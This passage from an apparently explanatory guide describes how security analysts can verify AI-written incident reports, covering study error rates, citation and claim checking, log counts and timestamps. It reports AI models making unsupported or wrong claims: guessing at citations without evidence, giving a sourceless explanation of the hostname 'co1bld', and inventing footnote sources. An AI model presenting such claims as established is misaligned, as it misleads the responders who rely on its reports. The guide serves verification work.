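|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 14% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 100% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 63% | 85% |
| Average | 0% | 93% | 44% | 57% |

The zeros include "uncertain" verdicts, which the researchers counted as wrong. The paper's results table lists 264 of the 400 verdicts as uncertain, although its text says that the models called the attack benign. An uncertain verdict sends the alert to a person, whereas a benign one may close it, so the basic version was less dangerous than the zeros suggest. The exception was Gemma, which called everything benign and therefore also scored perfectly on the harmless logs.

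With queries, the average for harmless logs rose only from 44% to 57%. A SOC that used GPT-5-mini would still have to review every false alarm, though only 2 of the 400 verdicts on harmless logs were "malicious". Eilertsen and colleagues reasonably prefer uncertainty to a wrong verdict, but most alerts of this kind are false, so the time saved depends mainly on the harmless cases.

A hundred runs on the same half-hour of logs can show how consistent a model is but can't show how well it would do on other attacks. The researchers also told the model what to look for when choosing its queries, including repeated login failures and scanning, both of which were part of the attack. This may have made the searches easier than in a real investigation.

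The scoring covered only the verdicts. In one example from the paper, a model's output lists 286 failed logins to the account "daryl" from 127.0.0.1 and includes that address as an indicator of compromise. Every computer uses 127.0.0.1 for itself, so a search for it on other machines would return large amounts of ordinary activity. The model's verdict of "malicious" counted as correct, whether or not the number of failed logins was right.

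### Why the error rates differ

The five results below are almost impossible to rank because each team scored a different unit.

| Study | Evidence | Strongest or only models | What the team scored | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatiwala and colleagues | One phone | GPT-4 | Each extracted item | 2 of 42 (5%) |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | One server, two half-hours | GPT-5-mini | Each verdict, with queries | 7.5% on the attack, 43.5% on harmless logs |
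| Das and colleagues | Two phones | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B | Each factual claim | 28% unsupported or contradicted |
| Anand and colleagues | 51 log scenarios | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Each attack event or log segment | 12 of 19 lateral movements missed in OpTC by the best model |
| Jajodia and colleagues | 25 incidents | GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Each complete investigation | 17 of 25 (68%) by the best model |

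The larger the unit being scored, the more chances a model has to fail. Jajodia and colleagues' 25 investigations contain 229 questions, about nine each. If a model answered each question correctly 88% of the time, independently of the others, it would get every question right in about 8 of the 25 investigations, which is the number the best model achieved.

Scoring only the verdict can hide errors. Suppose 10.0.4.17, the machine in the invented incident, is infected. Eilertsen and colleagues' method would give full marks to a model that called the alert malicious, even if it supported that verdict with the summary's four wrong or misleading statements, which Das and colleagues' method would catch.

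Results also depend on the task. Khatiwala and colleagues gave GPT-4 individual rows and asked for values that were mostly visible in them, while Das and colleagues asked for a whole report, which leaves much more room for interpretation. Small changes to the set-up can also have large effects. After Anand and colleagues rewrote their instructions to define each task more precisely and name common sources of false alarms, GPT-5 mini's score for finding persistence rose from 0.12 to 0.58, on a scale where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms. The team had studied errors on some of the test scenarios while rewriting, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller on new logs.

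A security team that wants to know its own error rate would learn more by checking a sample of its reports than by using any of these percentages.

### The claims nobody has tested

In the studies that separate errors by type of claim, many of the errors involve meaning or attribution. Models linked correct values to the wrong app, read hostile intent into file names and turned technical records into findings. Wrong values were rare in Khatiwala and colleagues' extraction test but common in Peterson's test with hashes, so long strings deserve extra suspicion. Das and colleagues did not break down the unsupported claims they found by subject, so their paper does not show whether times, counts or statements about people were most often unsupported.

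Timing errors are particularly hard to find in the results. AuditBench's answer key includes the time of each attack event for three of its four tasks, but the main results combine the time with other details, so they do not show how often a model found the right event but gave the wrong time.

Khatiwala and colleagues' paper contains one timestamp conversion that a reader can recompute. The phone stored the time as 1617477858090 milliseconds since the beginning of 1970, which is 19:24:18 UTC on 3 April 2021. The extracted value is 15:24:18, which is correct in US Eastern time. But the table showing the extraction gives no time zone, and a responder who assumed it was UTC would place the event four hours too early.

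Studiawan and colleagues, cited by Das and colleagues, propose a standard method for testing a model's timeline analysis by comparing it with a dataset in which the correct answers are known. For incident response, such a test would need to score every timestamp separately, because if it mainly rewarded similar wording, one wrong digit would barely lower the score.

The answer key also needs precise times. When Anand and colleagues built their OpTC scenarios, the official attack times often differed from the log times by seconds, and they had to match the events by hand. An error of a few seconds hardly matters for finding a stolen file, but it would matter a great deal for deciding whether connections recur every 78 seconds.

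None of these studies tested whether a model could calculate the interval between connections, estimate jitter or tell a beacon from a harmless program on a timer. Most of the models they used are also well behind current ones. A current model may calculate intervals very reliably by writing a short program, but these studies provide no error rate that a responder could apply to a claim like "every 78 seconds".

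## Turning an AI report into claims that can be checked

A responder has to check each claim like "every 78 seconds" against the source records because there is no error rate for such claims. This is difficult with the invented summary because it doesn't cite a file, record or query. An analyst can add these in a fixed order, starting with the data.

### Preserving the data and identifying each record

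The analyst first saves a copy of the source data that nobody will edit. Many SIEMs delete old logs on a schedule, so the log line behind a finding may be gone by the time somebody questions it. The analyst then computes each file's hash with an algorithm such as SHA-256, which gives a different string if even one character changes. AppliedIR's *User Guide* describes software that enforces this order. The software stores a file's hash when the analyst registers the file, and findings cannot refer to unregistered files.

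A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since it was first hashed, but not that it was complete or correct at that point. Das and colleagues found program errors in the output for 13 groups of records from their first phone. They also found a duplicate export, and they left out whatever they could not resolve. In an incident, a duplicate file could double the count of failed logins.

Software often converts logs before a model reads them, and that software should be a fixed script. *Automated Post-Incident Policy Gap Analysis via Threat-Informed Evidence Mapping* (2026) uses one Python script to turn Windows event logs into tables, so that every run of the model starts from identical evidence. Conversion can still damage data. *witness*, an open-source program that checks forensic findings against tool output, stores the cells of imported tables as text because converting an account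 ID such as 00417 to a number would drop the leading zeros.

Every record also needs an identifier that stays the same when someone reloads the data. Khatiwala and colleagues build one from the record's location. For example, they hash the phone's ID with the path and name of a WhatsApp database, keep the first eight characters, and add the table and row, which gives 788492af_messages_42. Because the hash covers the location and not the content, the same identifier can point to different text if someone edits the row or exports the table in another order. Storing a hash of the file's contents with the identifier would make such a change detectable.

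Several lines in Zeek's web log can share one uid, so a citation to one of those lines should also give the log's name and the line number.

### Splitting a sentence into claims

Das and colleagues split a compound sentence only if the pieces kept the original meaning and the context they needed. They also stored the exact wording behind each claim so a reviewer could check the split. The first sentence of the invented summary, "Host 10.0.4.17 contacted 203.0.113.50 every 78 seconds", contains three claims.

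| Claim | Records to cite | Query | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0.4.17 connected to 203.0.113.50 | The uid of at least one connection | Find connections from the first address to the second | Nothing |
| The connections recurred at regular intervals | The uids of all such connections in the time window | Sort them by start time and subtract each start from the next | A limit on how much the intervals may vary |
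| The interval was 78 seconds | The same uids | The same subtraction | Whether 78 is the mean, the median or the most common value |

Each claim also needs the log's name and hash and the time window's start, end and time zone. Zeek's start times don't depend on a time zone, but a search window such as "09:00 to 17:00" is ambiguous without one.

The split matters because one claim can be true while another is false. Gaps of 5, 20 and 209 seconds average 78 seconds but are not regular. The word "every" also doesn't specify whether the pattern lasted an hour or a week.

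The summary includes none of these details, so nobody can check the three claims yet. The analyst returns them all, though they may be true.

Software can send back claims when it can't find the evidence they cite. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built a system that grades the work of personal-assistant agents, described in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*. A model must submit every claim with the type of evidence and its location. The system checks that location, and if it finds nothing, it returns the claim with the reason. A program compares exact values with the source, and a separate model judges interpretations. The system also keeps rejected claims so a reviewer can see what failed.

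The claim checks had a modest measured benefit. When the team switched them off, F1, a score that combines missed and false reports, fell from 0.96 to 0.93, and the cost fell by 40%. The whole gain came from checks on interpretations, and exact values were fairly rare in the test. An incident report contains many more exact values, such as times and counts, so this result is weak evidence of how much the checks would help there.

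### Asking for an answer or for a query

An analyst who wants to know how many logins failed can ask a model for the number or for a query that counts them. Asking for the number is quicker and requires no query language, but if someone doubts the model's number, there is nothing to rerun. If the analyst has a query, a colleague can read it to see which records it selects, run it on the saved file and get the same count as the analyst.

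The query takes more time, and someone on the team has to be able to read it. It may also fail to run. *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models* (2025) had small models write queries in KQL, Microsoft's query language for logs. One set-up produced 427 syntax errors over five rounds. New instructions only reduced another group of errors from 860 to 793, including wrong column names and badly written time spans. Larger current models probably do much better. The query engine rejects most queries with such errors, so the errors waste time but don't put a false number in a report.

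A query that runs but selects the wrong data is more dangerous than one that fails to run. In *Introducing Protocol SIFT*, Lee gives this example request: "Parse the MFT and find persistence mechanisms established on February 10." The MFT is Windows' index of the files on a disk, and Lee shows the command that extracts it into a table. That command contains neither the date nor a definition of persistence, so rerunning it would reproduce the table without checking the choice of rows. To check that choice, the analyst would also need the query that selected the rows and the time zone of "February 10".

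A complete query can still answer the wrong question. In *find-evil*, the software developer vinayvobbili describes an agent that examined memory from a compromised Windows machine in a SANS training set. The agent listed the machine's network connections, found only internal addresses, and concluded that there was no external command and control. Rerunning the query would have returned the same list. According to the developer, however, the malware reached its server through the company's proxy, a machine that forwards web traffic, so the outside address could never appear in that list. The list correctly showed which addresses the machine connected to directly, but ruling out external command and control required finding where the traffic ended up.

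An analyst who writes the question in plain words next to the query gives a colleague a chance to notice such a mismatch.

### Correct answers, unsupported findings

A report that cites its sources still cannot be checked if the citations are labels defined only in the agent's session. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when the link between a label and a record is missing.

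The researchers used saved runs from an earlier study of attacks on AI agents, in which GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash carried out tasks at a simulated bank. The agents were asked to explain each action and list the inputs they relied on, using labels such as "in-3". The researchers then used a fixed rule to try to pick one action and one value, such as an account number, from each run. This gave a suitable pair in 64 of 96 runs.

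In one of these, an agent read a bill that contained an account number, sent money to that account and cited "in-3". A separate table linked in-3 to the bill. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then acted as investigators and answered three questions:

- Did the user's request contain the account number?
- Which earlier records contained it?
- Which of those records had the agent cited?

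The models could also answer that the evidence was insufficient. Yun and colleagues scored each answer twice, once against the complete record and once against the evidence the model had received. A correct guess could therefore match the complete record but still count as unsupported.

The first study gave both models the log of the agent's actions, either alone or with the agent's explanation, the original inputs, or both. The inputs included the user's request and the table of labels. The explanation did not help the models find the value. Luna listed the right records in 60 of 64 cases from the log alone and in 55 with the explanation, while Sonnet did so in 64 and 63.

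However, the explanation led to unsupported answers about citations. When the models had the log and the explanation but no table of labels, Luna made 27 unsupported claims about what the agent had cited, and Sonnet made 28. Of these, 18 of Luna's and 23 of Sonnet's happened to be correct.

Because the original inputs added several things at once, the second study changed only the table of labels. In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could settle the citation question without it. The results for those 28 cases were:

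| Model | Table of labels | Rightly declined | Supported and correct | Unsupported claims | Unsupported but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Missing | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Supplied | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | Missing | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Supplied | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet made 26 claims, of which 22 were right and 4 were wrong. A person with the same evidence could not have told the right claims from the wrong ones, and all 26 would have looked equally sound in a report. Even a correct answer can therefore be unverifiable. Sonnet gave the same correct answer about the bill with and without the table, but other people could confirm it only with the table.

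A test that only compared answers with an answer key would have missed most of this improvement. Across all 64 cases, the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that agreed with the complete record from 46 to 49, but it raised the number justified by the evidence from 26 to 49. For Luna, agreement rose from 43 to 49 and justified answers from 38 to 49. The size of the improvement is uncertain. When Yun and colleagues weighted each banking task equally, they estimated a gain of 32 percentage points for Sonnet (plausible range 15 to 51) and 14 points for Luna (about 0 to 30).

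Yun and colleagues also replaced labels like "in-3" with random strings to test whether the spelling encouraged guessing. Without the table, Luna's unsupported claims in the 28 cases fell from 21 to 14, but Sonnet's stayed at 26. Agreement between the models also did not guarantee that the data supported an answer. With the original labels and no table, both gave a correct but unsupported answer in 11 of the 64 cases.

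A simple program received the same evidence, searched for the value and looked up the labels. It answered or declined correctly in all 64 cases, with or without the table. The models still got 12 to 16 citation questions wrong even with the table. The researchers chose questions that a program could settle, so its perfect score is unsurprising. But many claims in an incident report are of this kind, so it makes little sense to leave them to a model.

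The percentages may not apply to security work. All the cases came from 13 tasks at one simulated bank, and the two models answered once under each condition, with reasoning switched off. The researchers also removed the table on purpose, so the paper doesn't estimate how often real systems lose it. Still, an AI report that cites "event 12" has the same weakness unless someone saves the table that links event 12 to a log line. That table has to come from the same session, because event 12 may be a different record in another session.

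### Letting a parser supply the facts

In a parser-first design, a parser, which is a program that reads data by fixed rules, extracts the times, addresses and counts, and the model only interprets them. SANS describes a roughly similar approach for Protocol SIFT, its experimental link between an AI agent and forensic tools. It says the tools remain the only source of analytical output and a person validates that output. SANS also warns that nobody has validated the system for use as evidence.

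*find-evil* uses this design because its agent was reading tool output of 50,000 lines and sometimes changed a digit in an address. A parser now lists the addresses and domains, and the agent compares its own reading with the list. *Holmes* (2026), which investigates attacks that flood a network with traffic, requires every item of key evidence to include an exact passage from the data given to the model. *SOCpilot* (2026) checks whether proposed responses follow policy. Its designers considered using a second model for this check but chose fixed rules because they give repeatable results that people can audit.

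The strictest of these designs is *witness*, a later program by the developer of *find-evil*. Each claim must name a record, a field and a value. The program rereads the record and rejects the claim if the value differs, as it did when a claim gave a process number as 1233 instead of 1332. In the developer's own test on two machines, it accepted all 519 supported claims and rejected all 564 unsupported ones. He built the test from 29 types of claim he already knew about, so the result is little evidence of how well the program catches unfamiliar mistakes.

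A strict checker can also refuse claims that are correct. *find-evil* had reported the domain www.venetodns.trade as the confirmed command-and-control server. The developer still believes this is correct, but *witness* refuses the claim because the domain appears only in loose text recovered from memory, and nothing links it to a program that ran. Like Sonnet's 22 correct guesses, the claim is probably true but unsupported. An analyst should keep refused claims like this one as leads, since dropping them could mean missing the attacker's server.

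### Testing whether the cited records exist

Cyber Triage's *DFIR+AI Primer* recommends automatically searching the original data for every item the AI mentions, using its path or time. This catches invented files and log lines with little effort. Das and colleagues distinguish failed citations that mistype the identifier of a real record, which the analyst can correct, from those that match nothing in the evidence.

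The test is already common in new tools. In 2026, SANS ran a competition called Find Evil! in which 90 incident responders evaluated 123 AI investigation systems. The rules required each system to trace every finding to a specific artefact, file, position or log entry. The winner, *mulder*, rejects any finding that cites a tool run that is not in its log. When announcing the results, SANS (2026) described fabrication as "effectively ruled out".

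*mulder* rejects findings that have no real tool run behind them, but some false claims presumably still pass this check. Its developer tested it on a public NIST case with 20 known facts and published the rate of claims that contradicted the answer key. The median rate over three runs was 10% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% with both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.

Yun and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When the models had the table available, 26 of their wrong citation answers named a record that did not belong. All of those records existed, so checking whether the cited record exists would have caught none of these errors.

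Some tools check more than whether the cited evidence exists. *VERDICT DFIR* reruns the tool each finding relies on and checks that the output has the same hash as the original, but every test still misses some wrong claims.

| What the program confirms | Used by | A wrong claim that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| The cited tool run exists | *mulder* | The model misread a row of the output |
| The quoted passage is in the evidence | *Holmes* | The passage is genuine but concerns a different event |
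| The tool gives the same output again | *VERDICT DFIR* | The output is right, but the conclusion is wrong |
| The field contains the stated value | *witness* | The address is right, but it belongs to the company's own proxy |

The proxy example, from the *witness* documentation, involves a claim that 172.16.4.10 was an external command-and-control server. Every value in the claim matched the record, so the program could reject it only because the developer had added a second rule that addresses reserved for internal networks cannot be external.

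Cyber Triage describes shortcut files that contained the hostname "co1bld". Claude said that the name came from Microsoft's internal build machines and that the files were harmless. When the investigator asked for a source, Claude had none, and the investigator's team found none online. Searching the files for "co1bld" would have confirmed that the name was there, but it would not have supported Claude's explanation.

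The same gap affects the sentence about 10.0.4.17. If it cited only one genuine connection record, it would pass an existence test. That record would support the claim that the machine contacted 203.0.113.50, but it could not support "every 78 seconds", because a single connection has no interval.

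## Checking quotations, counts and quoted statistics

An analyst can settle two of the four statements in the invented summary by searching the logs for the quoted line and recounting the failed logins to check "Forty logins failed". Both checks are quick, but they give wrong answers if the analyst searches for the wrong string or counts the wrong thing. AI-written reports also quote statistics from outside publications, which the analyst can check only by opening the publication.

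### Searching for the quoted words

The analyst first searches the saved log for the exact quoted words. The search should treat them as plain text. Many tools treat a search term as a pattern in which a full stop matches any character, so they can return lines that differ from the quotation.

An exact search of the server's log for "Failed password for admin from 203.0.113.50" finds nothing. The model may have invented the line, but a difference in formatting would also make an exact search fail. The analyst therefore removes such differences from the quotation and a working copy of the log, then searches again. One common difference comes from security teams, who deliberately write addresses as 203[.]0[.]113[.]5 so that nobody clicks on them by accident.

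| Difference | Usually harmless | Can change the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces and line breaks | A long line wrapped onto two | Spaces inside a file name or command |
| Capital letters | Domain names and file hashes | Linux user names and file paths |
| Character encoding | The same text stored as UTF-8 and UTF-16 | A look-alike letter from another alphabet in a domain name |
| Altered addresses | Brackets around the dots | Any change to the digits |
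| Omitted words | A gap that the writer marked and that leaves the sense intact | A missing word such as "not" or "invalid" |

If the second search also fails, the analyst looks for shorter pieces of the quotation. In the invented log, a search for lines that contain both "Failed password" and "admin" leads to this group (without the times and process numbers):

```
Invalid user admin from 203.0.113.5 port 50022
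Failed password for invalid user admin from 203.0.113.5 port 50022 ssh2
message repeated 5 times: [ Failed password for invalid user admin from 203.0.113.5 port 50022 ssh2]
```

The model dropped the words "invalid user" and added a zero to the address. It also left off the port and "ssh2", which doesn't change the meaning.

Checking the pieces one at a time would have missed the wrong address, because 203.0.113.50 appears in the evidence as the server that 10.0.4.17 contacted. A search for "203.0.113.5" can also mislead, because it matches 203.0.113.50 as well. Searching for "from 203.0.113.5 port" avoids this.

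The extra zero created the only link between the outbound connections and the password guessing. A responder who trusted the quotation would block 203.0.113.50 and leave 203.0.113.5 unblocked. The two addresses are close together, but they could belong to unrelated customers of the same provider.

### What "invalid user" means

OpenSSH, the program that handles remote logins on most Linux servers, wrote the line. The template is in *auth.c*, a file in Debian's copy of OpenSSH. The program writes "Failed password for", then "invalid user" if it has marked the account as invalid, and then the name, address and port.

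In *auth2.c* (Friedl, 2000), the server looks up the account at the first attempt on each connection and marks it as invalid if the lookup returns nothing. This happens when the account doesn't exist, but also when a real account isn't allowed to log in this way. An "Invalid user" log entry therefore doesn't prove by itself that the account is missing, though a neighbouring line usually shows whether it is.

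| Neighbouring line | What it means |
|---|---|
| Invalid user admin from 203.0.113.5 port 50022 | The server has no account called admin |
| User admin not allowed because account is locked | The account exists, but someone has locked it |
| User admin from 203.0.113.5 not allowed because not listed in AllowUsers | The account exists, but the settings don't let it log in remotely |

The invented log contains the first of these, so there was no admin account for the responder to lock. The attempts to log in as admin could not have succeeded with any password, because OpenSSH compares an invalid user's password with a fake entry and shuts the connection down if the two match. The attacker may still have got in under another name, so the analyst should also search for "Accepted" lines from 203.0.113.5, which OpenSSH logs when a login succeeds.

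### Who wrote the line

An attacker can influence the text of a login record. OpenSSH copies up to 100 characters of whatever user name the other side sends. Someone who sent "admin from 203.0.113.50" as a name could produce this line:

```
Failed password for invalid user admin from 203.0.113.50 from 198.51.100.7 port 40110 ssh2
```

The real source is the last address, 198.51.100.7. A model, or a program with a simple search pattern, could easily pick the first one.

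Other programs can also write lines that look like OpenSSH's. A tester who reported a fault to Red Hat, the Linux company, used the ordinary *logger* command to put three test messages in a system log. Anyone with access to a server may be able to do the same. To rule this out, the analyst checks the program name and process number on the line, then looks in the network log for a connection from 203.0.113.5 with source port 50022 at that time. A matching record from a separate machine is good evidence that the connection happened, although it doesn't show which user name or password the attacker tried.

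The search may also find the quotation in an alert, a ticket or an earlier AI summary that somebody saved in the SIEM. Such a copy doesn't confirm the quotation, because it may come from the same mistake.

### Counting attempts

"Forty logins failed" could refer to log lines, rejected passwords or connections, and the three counts can be very different. Before recounting, the analyst writes down four choices.

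| Choice | Rule for the invented incident |
|---|---|
| Event | One password that the server rejected |
| Field | The message text from OpenSSH, where it contains "Failed password for" |
| Window | The whole saved log, from its first timestamp to its last |
| Duplicates | Count a second copy of the same log line once, and count a repeat line as the number of repeats it gives |

The search text can change the count. Suppose a client tries three wrong passwords for admin on one connection. OpenSSH writes one line that begins "Invalid user" and three that begin "Failed password for invalid user". A case-insensitive search for "invalid user" finds at least four lines for three attempts. If the client reaches the server's limit on attempts, OpenSSH writes another line containing the same words.

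In the invented log, 40 lines match the rule, which is evidently where the model's number came from. But 8 of them begin with "message repeated 5 times". The other 32 lines record one attempt each, and the 8 repeat lines record 5 each, so the number of attempts is:

32 + (8 × 5) = 72

This depends on what "repeated 5 times" means. If the five included the ordinary line before the repeat line, the total would be 32 + (8 × 4) = 64. If the repeat line stood for one attempt plus five more, the total would be 32 + (8 × 6) = 80. The analyst has to find out which rule the logging software uses.

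The invented server uses rsyslog, a common Linux logging program. According to its source code, rsyslog writes the first message normally, then holds back and counts any identical ones that follow. When a different message arrives, it writes a repeat line with the number it held back. Six identical messages therefore produce one ordinary line and one that begins "message repeated 5 times", so 72 is right.

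The port numbers provide a second check. Messages count as repeats only if their text is identical, so the attempts behind a repeat line must share a source port, which normally means they came from one connection. Each of the 32 ordinary lines in the invented log has a different port, so there were 32 connections. Of these, 24 had one attempt and 8 had six, which again gives 24 + 48 = 72 attempts. Six is also the number of attempts OpenSSH normally allows per connection.

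### When the repeat rule changes

Analysts can't assume that every server compresses repeated messages this way. According to the rsyslog documentation, *$RepeatedMsgReduction* is off by default and not recommended. Its developers consider it a misfeature, partly because most log analysis tools can't handle the repeat lines.

A SIEM that counts lines would record 40 failures here. If the team corrected the number to 72 in its report and then wrote an alert rule with a threshold of 60, the rule would miss an exact repeat of the attack. The threshold has to use the same unit that the SIEM counts.

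The format of the repeat line also varies. Very old versions of rsyslog left out the original message, and Gerhards's *pmlastmsg* describes other logging programs that send only "last message repeated n times". A search for "Failed password" would skip those lines, so in the invented incident it would find 32 lines and miss 40 attempts. Versions of rsyslog before 7.3.2 could also combine identical messages from two different processes.

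Sometimes the line that records repeats is missing. Red Hat's fault report *"last message repeated..." message missing if rsyslog is shut down during repetition* describes a test with three identical messages. One log file contained the first message and a line giving two repeats, while another contained only the first message. Anyone who recounted from the second file would have found one event instead of three.

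rsyslog has three more habits that affect a count:

- If it holds back exactly one message, it writes that message as an ordinary line. Two lines with the same text can therefore be two real attempts, and a script that removes identical lines may delete one of them.
- A repeat line carries the time of the last repeat. If the line falls just inside the window, some of the attempts may have happened before the window began.
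- It can discard messages when too many arrive at once. It then reports how many "messages lost due to rate-limiting", and it discards them before it counts repeats. If the log contains such a notice, 72 is only a minimum.

### Missing rows and extra rows

Search tools often limit how many rows they return. If a tool with a 10,000-row limit returns exactly 10,000 rows for one day, the analyst can search each half of the day separately. If the halves return 10,000 and 7,200 rows, the day had at least 17,200, and the first half needs splitting again. Using the tool's count function is usually better than counting the displayed rows, although some tools also stop counting at a limit.

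An analysis agent may add its own row limit to a query to keep the output short. If the query asked for only the first 40 rows, a finding that "forty logins failed" may be too low. The analyst should check the query for commands such as "limit", "take" or "head".

Duplicate collection inflates counts. If two collectors forward the same server log to the SIEM, 40 lines become 80. Removing every identical line could delete real events, because an attacker can try two passwords in the same second and the two attempts may produce identical lines. A safer method is to count the lines from each collector separately and compare both numbers with the original file on the server. If an attacker controlled the server, though, that file may be less trustworthy than the collected copies.

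Records of network traffic can also be duplicated. Two sensors on the same route each record the same connection under a different identifier, so the analyst has to match addresses, ports and start times to find the duplicates.

Some network equipment records only a sample of the traffic, such as one packet in every 1,000. At that rate, a connection with ten packets has about a 1% chance of appearing in the data. If an attacker made 40 such connections, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of them would appear. Multiplying the number of sampled packets by 1,000 gives a reasonable estimate of total packets on a busy link, but it can't recover the number of short connections. Sampled data therefore can't support a statement that "no connections occurred".

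### Percentages

To check a percentage, the analyst needs both of the counts used to calculate it. In the invented log, 8 of the 32 connections (25%) produced 48 of the 72 attempts (67%). Both percentages are correct, but a report that gave either one without stating what it measured would mislead the reader.

Published reports can be just as unclear. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), the annual threat report of the EU's cybersecurity agency, analysed 4,875 incidents and could not link 28.5% of them to a sector. It says that, with those set aside, public administration was the most targeted sector with 38.2%. If that percentage excludes the unlinked incidents, it represents about 1,330 incidents. If it is a share of all 4,875, it represents about 1,860. The smaller number is more likely given the wording, but both readings are possible.

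Adding up percentages can also reveal the denominator. The same report gives the shares of incidents in public administration as 27% for France, 26.3% for Italy, 16.2% for Germany, 15.3% for Spain and 15.1% for Poland, which add up to 99.9%. The other 22 EU countries are very unlikely to have had almost no incidents, so the percentages probably cover only the five countries listed. If a model summarised this as "27% of attacks on public administration in the EU hit France", the claim would probably be wrong even though the number was copied correctly.

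### A statistic that changes on the way

An AI-written incident report may cite a background statistic, such as "More than 80% of social engineering worldwide now uses AI, according to ENISA." (Social engineering means tricking people into giving attackers access or information.) To check the statistic, the analyst opens the ENISA report and compares its population, year and wording with those in the incident report.

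The executive summary contains almost the same statement, so the model quoted its source fairly well. But the main text limits the statement to phishing emails and cites in a footnote a report by KnowBe4, a company that sells security training. KnowBe4 (2025) used data from one of its own products, KnowBe4 Defend. IT Security Guru (2025) printed the company's original announcement, so readers can trace how the statement changed.

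| Where the statistic appears | What it claims | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| KnowBe4's announcement | 82.6% of the phishing emails it analysed showed some use of AI | |
| ENISA, main text | Over 80% of all phishing emails identified from September 2024 to February 2025 used AI to some extent | One product's emails became all phishing emails |
| ENISA, executive summary | AI-supported phishing was over 80% of observed social engineering worldwide | Emails became social engineering of every kind |

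News coverage introduced further changes. Cyber Daily's *AI-powered phishing attacks rose sharply in the last 6 months* (2025) replaced "some use of AI" with "AI-generated elements". MediaPost's *Phishing For AI* gave the start of the period as September 2004, 20 years too early. It also reported a 53.5% increase over the year, which could mean that the share rose from about 54% to 82.6% or that the number of such emails grew by 53.5%.

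The incident report should therefore attribute the figure to KnowBe4 and limit it to the phishing emails it analysed. Even then, the figure is weak evidence about phishing in general, because one company's customers may not receive typical emails. It also can't show whether an attacker used AI to write the phishing email in the invented incident.

### Sources that don't exist

Trying to open each cited source also exposes references that a person or a model made up. According to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule in Germany found fabricated sources in two ENISA reports from the previous October and November. In one of them, 26 of 492 footnotes (about 5%) were wrong.

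*ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* is probably one of the two, although heise online doesn't name them. It came out in October 2025, and its change log records edits to the references in December 2025 and January 2026.

A broken link alone is weak evidence of fabrication, because websites move their pages. The researchers found stronger evidence in a link to a supposed Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group. The address contained the name APT29, but Microsoft calls that group Midnight Blizzard. A model could easily generate such an address from the group's better-known name. ENISA admitted the mistakes, blamed human error, and said it had allowed AI to make minor editorial changes.

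A statement with an invented source may still be true, so the false footnotes don't show that 5% of the report's statements were false. An analyst who finds a dead link can search for the title and look for an archived copy. If neither search finds anything, the analyst should remove the citation and treat the statement as unsupported.

### Correct arithmetic, unsupported statistic

A real source with consistent numbers can still be unreliable. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from MIT Sloan and the company Safe Security, had the subtitle "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". Ransomware is malware that locks or steals data so that the attacker can demand payment.

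Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, gave the counts behind the percentage as slightly more than 2,272 of about 2,800 attacks, or 80.83%. These figures are consistent. Dividing 2,272 by exactly 2,800 gives 81.14%, but a total of 2,811, which rounds to 2,800, would give 80.83%.

The weakness was in what the researchers had counted. Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware* quotes the paper as attributing the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", so an attack could count because the group behind it used AI for something, even if not in that attack. In the title of an MIT Sloan blog post, this became a claim that 80% of ransomware attacks now use AI. The period also changed, from 2024 in the passage Briefly quotes to 2023–2024 in Sivesind's article.

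Security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. He also pointed out that it included Emotet, which had not existed for years. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that specialists could not tell how the researchers had established that AI was involved. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that MIT Sloan then withdrew the paper. The school also gave the blog post a more neutral title.

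A model may still repeat the 80% figure, either from its training data or from one of the articles that quoted it. Before using an outside statistic, the analyst should look for the source's method and search for its title together with "withdrawn" or "corrected", because an old copy of a paper won't show a later withdrawal or correction.

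## Checking timestamps, order and durations

In the invented summary, the phishing mail arrived about five hours before the first connection. The mail's time comes from the mail gateway, which accepts email from outside, and the connection's time comes from a Zeek sensor. An analyst who searched the logs would find both times, but the five-hour gap would still be wrong. To check it, the analyst has to find out what each time records, which time zone it is in and how accurate the clock was.

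### What a timestamp records

A timestamp may show when an event happened, when a program wrote the log line, when the line reached the SIEM, or when a file last changed. Most people assume it shows when the event happened.

| What the time records | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The event | Zeek's ts field, taken from a connection's first packet | Zeek writes the line when the connection ends, so the lines may not be in order of start time |
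| The writing of the log line | The $msec field of the web server nginx | A download that took ten minutes appears ten minutes after it began |
| Arrival in the SIEM | The event.ingested field in Elastic's log format | A laptop that was offline all day appears to do everything in one minute |
| A change to a file | The modification time of a Windows file | A copied file keeps its old modification time but gets a new creation time, so it seems to have changed before it existed |

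One field can also mix these meanings. In Elastic's format, @timestamp normally holds the time of the event, but if the source supplies no time, it typically holds the time when the collecting software first received the event. An agent that sorts by @timestamp will produce a timeline that looks orderly but places some events later than they happened.

An email also carries several timestamps. The sender's software writes the Date header, so an attacker can set it to anything. Each mail server that handles the message adds a line with its own time, and the later lines come from servers the recipient's company controls. The gateway's log is therefore a better source than the Date header, but an analyst still has to check which event "arrived" refers to. In the invented log, the gateway accepted the mail at 20:58:40. The mail server delivered it to the mailbox later, and the user can only have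 opened it after that.

### Time zones and daylight saving

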